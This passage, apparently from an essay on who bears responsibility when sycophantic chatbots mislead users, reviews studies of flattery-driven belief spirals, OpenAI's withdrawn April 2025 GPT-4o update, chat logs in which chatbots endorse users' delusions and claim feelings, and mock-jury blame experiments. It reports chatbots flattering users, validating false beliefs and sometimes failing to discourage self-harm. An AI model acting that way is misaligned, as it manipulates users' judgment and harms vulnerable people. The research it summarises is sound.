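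1. Ben states an opinion. At 50% he is as likely to say that the plan will fail as that it will work. At 80% he says that it will work four times out of five.
2. The chatbot finds two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 3/5 chance of being favourable if the plan is sound and a 2/5 chance if it is hopeless.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever will most strengthen Ben's belief in the opinion he has just stated, even if it is false. The number *π*, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic.
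4. Ben revises his belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose Ben says that the plan will work and the chatbot reports a favourable fact. The probability he gives the plan rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 60%.

A second favourable fact raises his confidence to 69% and a third to 77%. Once he has heard 12 more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, he is over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

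In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, users talking to an impartial chatbot almost never spiralled catastrophically into certainty about a false answer. Spirals were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was, half of the users spiralled. Replies that are always sycophantic contain no information about the world, so the user becomes sure of one answer or the other by chance. At every level, a chatbot that made random false claims, whatever the user thought, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one.

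The simulated chatbot agrees with whatever the user has just said, which makes the user more likely to say it again. It has no goal of convincing anyone of anything. This fits Ben's case, where nobody planned his mistake.

### Flattery without lies

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements, though it could still choose which of the two facts to report. Spirals became less common but did not disappear.

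In the model, an impartial chatbot reports a favourable fact about a hopeless plan 40% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters but never lies can give a hopeful Ben a favourable fact whenever at least one of the two available facts is favourable, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. Ben would expect an impartial chatbot to give him good news about a sound plan only 60% of the time. A hopeless plan described by the flatterer therefore looks slightly better to him than a sound plan described impartially.

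Early luck matters a great deal. When Ben expresses doubt, the same chatbot supports it and gives him good news only 16% of the time. Across his hopeful and doubtful moments, good news becomes more likely than bad only once he is about 71% sure of the plan. If he starts at 50% confidence, he will usually drift towards the truth. But if his first three facts happen to be favourable, his confidence reaches 77%, and after that each round is more likely to raise it than lower it.

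In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) also describe sycophancy as a bias in the evidence people see, rather than as a source of falsehoods. They tested this on people trying to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

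### Telling the rational user

In another version of the model, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. In each round she revises her opinion of the chatbot as well as her answer to the question. Catastrophic spirals fell to at most a percent or two of conversations, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50% they declined, because users can tell that a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with everything. Informed users did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

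Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, so she convicts all 60, although she would have convicted nobody without the test. Knowing the prosecutor's strategy does not make her immune to it, because the test result is still evidence of guilt.

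However, nobody has deceived the judge, who knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. The informed user is in a similar position. If she starts at 50% and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave, probability theory limits how often she can become 99% sure of a falsehood. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible, this can happen in at most about one conversation in 99. Anyone who acts on 99% certainty has to accept roughly that rate of error. Informed users therefore remain vulnerable, but the danger to any one user is small. The problem is more serious for a company with a vast number of users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

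In the model, most of the harm comes from users not knowing about the sycophancy, as the scam analogy requires. The model also proves that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or illness, but it is weaker evidence of how real people would do. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on human resistance, but she has no one else to ask and cannot close the app. In the version without a warning, she also never questions her assumption that the chatbot is impartial, however often it agrees with her, whereas a real person might become suspicious after twenty rounds.

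People enjoy praise and may not discount it even when they know they should. In 2025, The New York Times reported on the delusional spirals of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept talking to them.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. In the other two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it.

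| Experiment | People | Effect on conviction of being right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, eight-turn live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read approval. The style of the reply they had read did not significantly affect their judgments, so a colder tone would probably not have protected them.

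All these figures compare approval with criticism. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure.

Another large experiment seems to contradict these results, but the difference may lie in the comparison, since a flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and offering more considerations on the user's side. Yet on average the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts they surveyed had not expected. Presumably even a biased adviser mentions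 some points that people had not considered.

This makes it harder to say what caused Ben's loss. The chatbot may have made little difference if he would have invested without any advice, and it may even have mentioned a few risks he had missed. But if it talked him out of doubts that would have stopped him, he would not have invested without it. Averages over 1,500 people cannot show which happened to him.

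### Whether people notice

Participants in the Stanford-led research rated the flattering and the critical chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). This suggests that they could not tell when a chatbot was too agreeable. The evidence is indirect, because someone may notice that a reply is friendly and still think it fair. Mistaking flattery for objectivity matters because, in the experiment with human and AI labels, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was more objective.

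People miss the flattery partly because chatbots rarely say outright that the user is right. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this conduct "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship. People would probably laugh if a friend said this with a straight face, but they can mistake it for analysis when it comes from a chatbot.

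Like Ben, participants in these experiments had nothing to compare their chatbot with, because they met only one kind. But even a comparison doesn't always help. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices solved problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and half of them noticed no difference. When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept believing the theory and rated that chatbot as unreliable.

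Many of the same people could describe everyday chatbots that contradicted themselves to agree with the user. So they knew about sycophancy in general but often missed it when they encountered it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the Stanford research, told Stanford that users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

Some users notice flattery and act on it. The ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* changed their settings, gave the chatbot a sterner persona, had it write prompts against its own flattery, or moved to another product. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is. Ben might have got a franker answer if he had asked what usually goes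 wrong with businesses like his instead of announcing that he had a great idea. But he would first have needed to suspect a problem, just as he would have before testing the chatbot on a silly plan.

### Warnings about flattery

A company could prompt that suspicion by warning users. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as reasonable. One group saw no warning, while the others saw one in a banner above the chat throughout the conversation.

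The table shows the effect of each banner in standard deviations, compared with no banner. A useful warning would make people less convinced that they are right and more willing to make amends.

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's integrity | Conviction of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human." | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
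| The same, plus harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective. No banner significantly changed what people believed about their quarrel or what they meant to do about it. People also felt just as understood and cared for regardless of the banner. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling. They also mention that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

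The trial can't rule out a small benefit from the warning banners. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the gap in conviction between affirmed and criticised participants works out at roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The best estimate for the strongest banner is 0.09, about a seventh of that gap, and the most favourable end of its margin of error is 0.20, about a third.

Labelling a reply as AI-written had a similar result in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment. People trusted the reply less than one they thought a human had written, but it influenced them just as much. A company that tells users only that they are talking to a machine has probably done very little to protect them.

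### Warnings about persuasion

The main evidence that warnings can work comes from politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic, then talked to a chatbot that tried to change those views. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy, can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

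Without the warning, opinions moved by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, whereas the stronger warnings in the flattery trial lowered trust without reliably reducing influence.

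The difference probably lies in what people must do to heed each warning. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the existing opinions of most participants, who could resist it by keeping those opinions. Someone who resists flattery about a quarrel has to consider that they may have behaved badly, which is much harder, and a banner doesn't help them do it. A trial that used the same warning against both kinds of influence could test this explanation.

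If this is correct, the same general warning would protect Ana better than Ben, and ignoring it would count more heavily against her. Her adviser had to persuade her to do something she had not been planning, so a warning could have made her hold back, whereas Ben's chatbot told him what he already hoped was true.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

A longer lesson might help where a banner does not. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the player acts as a language model going through the stages of its training. They had 274 people either play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to give to charity, give money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it was promoting.

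People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of the untrained people gave in, about 37% of the trained people would. The margin of error runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction, and with only about 90 people in each scenario, the result for the scam-like request alone is uncertain. The game also made the charity's appeal less successful, so it may partly have made people harder to persuade of anything. However, among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a reason.

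Other results on teaching are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their chatbot use in a science task. But Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

Fan and colleagues tested people minutes after the game, when they had just been thinking about how chatbots work. Ben would have had to remember such a lesson for weeks or months while thinking about his business.

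### Two decades of anti-phishing training

Employers have long tried to teach staff to resist phishing emails, in which a criminal imitates a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Early laboratory studies found that such lessons worked well.

Large trials in real workplaces have been much less encouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation, through eight months of fake phishing emails. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to no lesson. Trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had just taken the organisation's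 compulsory annual security course also did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. This doesn't mean that most of them were careless, because someone who is fooled by only one email in ten has a 57% chance of clicking at least once in eight emails.

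More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. The lesson may have taught them something, or people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because finishing a non-interactive lesson brought no such benefit, but they don't rule out the second.

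An earlier trial had even worse results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons given after a click on a phishing email could make people more likely to fall for later ones. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that the training seemed to make some employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, it also found that a simple email about the consequences of failing again worked as well as the lesson. The benefit of training may therefore come mostly from the reminder.

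Warnings attached to the suspicious emails themselves worked well in the 2021 trial. Such warnings reach people when they have to decide, and concern the particular message in front of them. The banners in the flattery trial were also visible throughout, but they described a general tendency without identifying which sentences to doubt.

Phishing is only partly comparable to Ben's case. Ben had three weeks to think, while an employee with a full inbox may click on a fake email after two seconds. But Ben wanted the praise to be true, whereas the employee has no wish to be deceived and can simply delete the email.

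### Should Ben have known better?

By 2026 it was reasonable to expect Ben to know, as many users do, that chatbots tend to flatter people. But the experiments suggest that this knowledge often doesn't help people recognise flattery in their own conversations. Anyone who says Ben should have seen through the praise is asking him to do something that many ordinary people fail to do.

A failure is not excusable just because it is common. Most drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit, and we still blame them because they could easily slow down. The better argument for Ben is that people who were trying to judge fairly and saw an explicit warning on the screen remained about as sure of themselves as people who saw no warning. If he could not have corrected his judgment by trying, it is unfair to blame him for not correcting it.

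If Ben had read a clear warning and the praise had still influenced him, his excuse, like Zaire's, would be that he lacked control, not knowledge. The scam analogy would then fit him less well, though he might be no more to blame.

None of this excuses Ben for failing to consult anyone else. The warning trials measured what people thought after talking to a chatbot, not whether a warning would lead them to see an accountant before spending £10,000. People who are bad at discounting praise may still be able to follow an instruction such as "show this plan to someone who knows the trade before you pay for anything". Ben could have done that while still believing in his plan. So the fourth premise of the analogy, that users could not close the knowledge gap by taking reasonable care, is fairly well supported for a user who has only the chatbot to consult, but much weaker for one who has weeks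 to decide and other people to ask.

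## What companies knew and could control

The third premise of the scam analogy is that companies know far more than users about how their products influence people. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 and published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, in training for these updates, several reward signals score the model's answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the chatbot behaves.

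The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the thumbs-up data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

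Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the staff who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and discouraged this behaviour in its published guidelines, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

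The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the faulty version had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

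OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, which widened the knowledge gap between the company and its users. Someone who had learned over several months how far to trust ChatGPT's opinion had no reason to think on 25 April that this experience was out of date.

OpenAI's position was a little better than that of the car dealer who vouches for brakes he has never checked, because it did check many things about its model. But it did not check for flattery, which was the problem that emerged. Its trial with users could not have made up for this, because the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander said that designers must test their products on users before calling a harm unpredictable, and they presumably meant tests that look for the harm.

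The problem was also foreseeable. Sharma and colleagues had found in 2023 that raters often choose answers that agree with them, so adding a reward for approval was an obvious risk. That risk may look clearer in hindsight, since OpenAI was combining many changes and each had passed its own test. OpenAI also chose what to put in these accounts, and documents disclosed in lawsuits may give a fuller picture. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, so what OpenAI did admit is probably accurate.

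The episode is stronger evidence of what OpenAI could control than of what it knew. OpenAI softened the behaviour overnight and removed the update within days, which a novelist could not do with a printed book. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model whose behaviour worried its testers, even if its metrics were good. A company that made the same mistake after May 2025 would have a much weaker excuse.

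### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week, including signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and mania (a state of extreme energy and excitement that can lead to psychosis).

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
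|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For emotional reliance, OpenAI distinguished healthy use from an attachment that displaces the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. With roughly 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added to get a total.

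OpenAI warned that its system also flags people who are well, a common problem in detecting rare conditions. As an invented example, suppose 5 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995. The measured rate would be 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, and three of those seven users would have been flagged by mistake.

Even a perfect count would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and OpenAI pointed out that mental distress exists in every society. The estimates cover anyone who shows the signs, including people who were ill before they used a chatbot and people whom it helped. They leave out people like Ben, who was healthy and lost his savings. OpenAI published no estimate of how many users act on bad advice because the chatbot praised their plans.

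The same document contains evidence that OpenAI could control how its model behaved. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, then tested it on over 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The new version behaved as the company wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies in such conversations fell by 65% in real use. OpenAI set the standard and graded the results itself, and it chose test conversations on which models tend to fail, so the 27% figure does not describe ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies also agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Still, if a company can improve its product this much in about two months, the earlier behaviour was not inherent in the technology.

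OpenAI added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests only with this update, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. It also announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls in September 2025.

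### Conversations of 19 harmed users

Companies hold most of the records that could show how chatbots treat people in trouble. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses the largest outside collection, 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or a support group called the Human Line Project.

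The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They then used a language model to score every message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fitted, taking into account the three messages before it. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the most sensitive. To check the model, people coded 560 samples by hand, and its results matched the majority's coding 78% of the time.

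On average, 29% of the chatbot's messages to a user endorsed a delusion, meaning an impossible or wildly implausible belief that was not part of a joke or story, compared with about 15% of users' own messages. Length may partly explain the difference, since a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question. About 21% of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was conscious or had feelings. In one case, a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led a user to believe he had invented a way to see the future, and the chatbot flattered him for deciding to tell the space agencies.

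The researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. In its next few messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. Software classified it as encouraging or enabling self-harm in about 10%, but this figure is unreliable because people who checked ten messages with that label agreed with only three. The 69 messages also came from very few people, and only three users sent five or more of them.

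These numbers come from people who volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell from the numbers whether the chatbots' endorsements did harm. To find out, we would need to know how often chatbots endorse the odd ideas of people who come to no harm.

### Who kept the delusions going

Perhaps the chatbots merely echoed people who would have become deluded anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this explanation on the same logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely. After *k* further turns by whoever is being influenced, the remaining effect of one message is

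*β* · *e*^(−*λk*),

where *β* is its initial strength and *λ* is how fast it fades. The effect is in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Influence | *β* | *λ* | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
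| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but it was almost gone three turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over many messages, the largest cumulative effect by far was the chatbot's influence on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had said.

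A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs significantly worse. This is evidence against the echo explanation, but it isn't conclusive because it relies on the order of events. If a user was becoming manic during a long night, both sides' messages might have become stranger by the hour even if the chatbot had no effect on the illness. An experiment could separate the two possibilities, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

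The results complicate the argument that users are responsible for these conversations because they steer them. Users often introduced the delusion, but the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier messages did much to sustain it. A user can't easily see that tendency, but a company can test for it by checking whether a chatbot recovers after a bad reply. If ordinary praise works the same way, the chatbot's enthusiasm in Ben's third week came partly from its enthusiasm in the first, and he would have taken it for a fresh opinion.

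### The same conversations with other models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 stretches of these conversations to a range of models. At each point the model saw the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply, which the researchers scored but did not add to the conversation. They counted a reply as delusional if, for example, the model endorsed an impossible belief or claimed to be conscious.

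Among OpenAI's models, about 32% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo were delusional, 50% from GPT-4o and 16% from the much newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also far more likely than the original chatbots to discourage users from harming themselves or others. The researchers picked these stretches of conversation because they contained harmful behaviour, so the rates are much higher than in normal use, and they may not hold for models of late 2026. Still, the comparison shows that the behaviour got worse before it got better, rather than fading steadily as the technology advanced. The GPT-4o that Moore and colleagues tested still did badly, which suggests that withdrawing the April update did not solve the problem.

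Long conversations remained a weakness. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different conversations and standards, but the gap is a good reason not to rely only on a company's own tests.

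### How common the harm is

There is little evidence about how often chatbots make people psychotic. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a rough estimate by surveying readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He invited them without naming the topic, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to answer. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

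Alexander received 4,156 responses, which reported 77 cases. He assumed each respondent had about 150 such people, or 623,400 in all, which gives one case per 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To check the method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied rates close to the true ones. This supports the arithmetic, but people are much more likely to know a friend's name than to know whether that friend has delusions. Alexander acknowledged that the survey would miss cases that friends had not noticed.

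Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit.

| What the respondent reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| The person had another risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No earlier risk factor, and the person became eccentric but not psychotic | 16 |
| No earlier risk factor, and the person became fully psychotic | 6 |

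Only the last group, a tenth of the cases, fits the common picture of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. Alexander therefore put the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year. This figure is based on six cases, and a friend who mentions no earlier illness may not know about one. If the rate held for 900 million users, it would still mean 9,000 people a year.

OpenAI estimated that 7 in 10,000 users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. It counted signs from any cause, so the figure is not a count of ChatGPT's victims. Alexander's much lower estimate of 1 in 10,000 in a year included only cases that somebody had noticed and connected with a chatbot.

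### Users who were already vulnerable

Most of the people in Alexander's survey had an earlier illness or another risk factor. The same may be true of the 19 Stanford participants. The software flagged at least five messages about having a mental disorder from each of 15 participants, though it made many mistakes in this category and counted self-diagnoses. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed media reports of such cases and concluded that chatbots may encourage delusions, especially in vulnerable people, according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*.

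A company could argue that the illness, not its product, was to blame, and as a claim about cause this is partly right. Suppose 100 people with bipolar disorder use a chatbot heavily, 20 of them would have had a manic episode this year anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 25. The chatbot has then caused five episodes, though it may be impossible to tell which five, and the company is not responsible for the other 20 happening. But the chatbot may also have made some of those 20 longer or more severe. Morrin told Scientific American that the feedback between user and chatbot might deepen and sustain delusions in a new way.

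The users' vulnerability counts against the company on the separate question of whether it was careless. As in the kumquat example, the number of people affected matters. A man who flatters a new acquaintance has no reason to suspect a psychotic illness, while a company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that many of them have one. OpenAI's remark that mental distress exists in every society is a fair defence on cause, but in making it OpenAI also concedes that it could expect such users. Since October 2025 it has had its own estimate of how many there are, which it published, so its competitors can hardly claim that they had no warning.

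A product for the general public can't always be made safe for everyone. How much a company owes its vulnerable users depends on how much a precaution would burden everybody. Shops sell peanuts although peanuts kill a few people every year. They label them, but the only way to make peanuts safe for people with an allergy is to stop selling them peanuts. The basic precaution for a chatbot is to decline to agree with claims such as that passing aircraft are stealing a user's thoughts, which takes almost nothing away from anyone else.

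False alarms do more harm when the company takes stronger measures. A system that wrongly flags 3 users in every 10,000, as in the invented example above, would flag about 270,000 healthy people a week among 900 million. Making the chatbot more careful or having it suggest talking to a friend would do them little harm, but suspending their accounts or calling their families would do more. Alerting a contact the user chose in advance is a reasonable compromise, though people who don't expect to become ill may never choose one.

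Illness usually makes the user less blameworthy too, because psychosis weakens both judgment and control. Ana's excuse was different, since she was well but lacked a fact. Illness may only partly excuse someone who knows his own history. If a man with bipolar disorder has had a manic episode after several nights with a chatbot, and his doctor has told him to stop using it at night, he has some responsibility for ignoring that advice while he is well, much as a driver with epilepsy has for not taking his medicine. The company would be no less careless if it had built a chatbot that agreed with his delusions.

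## How people assign blame to companies, chatbots and victims

If Ben sued the company, a jury might decide how much of the loss was his own fault. His family and neighbours would judge him too, but without a court's instructions. Several recent studies have asked ordinary people whom they blame when an AI system plays a part in some harm. In most of the cases studied, the person harmed is not the person who used the system, so the findings are only indirect evidence of how people would judge Ben, but they do show what moves blame towards or away from a company.

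### A mock jury for AI accidents

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. They first taught the participants that an action counts as fault in a negligence case if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and an observer could have foreseen harm of that kind. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company behind it.

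| Case | What happened | Verdicts that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice, using an AI tool and other software, and posted recordings of her pleading for rescue. A scammer played one to her husband, who sent the money without calling her. | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with kidney disease got an AI diet plan from a friend, ignored its warning to see a doctor, and followed the friend's own advice to fast. | 10% |
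| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced long passages for other users. The publisher cancelled the book deal. | 40% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website. It deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared. | 37% |

The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law turns fault into money, then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each side would pay or receive.

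In the first phase, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one of their two cases. Participants blamed it in a quarter of all verdicts, most often when it had visibly done something, such as deleting files. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Others blamed the AI a little but added that the company should have taught it better.

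The kidnapping case is the closest to an ordinary scam, although participants could not assign fault to the scammer, who had disappeared. When the AI was removed from the list, they assigned about a fifth of the fault to the family on average, and most of the rest to the fan. But participants disagreed a good deal. In one group of 44 verdicts, only seven gave the family between 1% and 20% of the fault, and the other 37 gave it either none or more than 20%. The man who ignored the warning about his kidneys was assigned much more, 64% on average. The two cases differ in several ways, but the gap fits Sorell and Whitty's view that ignoring a warning adds a lot to a victim's share of the fault.

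### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues studied where people put the AI's share of the blame when they can no longer assign it to the AI. They call it "blame leakage" if some of that share moves to the victim or the user instead of the company. To measure leakage, they used two benchmarks for where the share ought to go.

The answers of two participants, A and B, show the difference most clearly. In the first phase, both divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way.

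| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both participants, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Benchmark 1: the company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Benchmark 2: the other three keep their proportions | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| A, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| B, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

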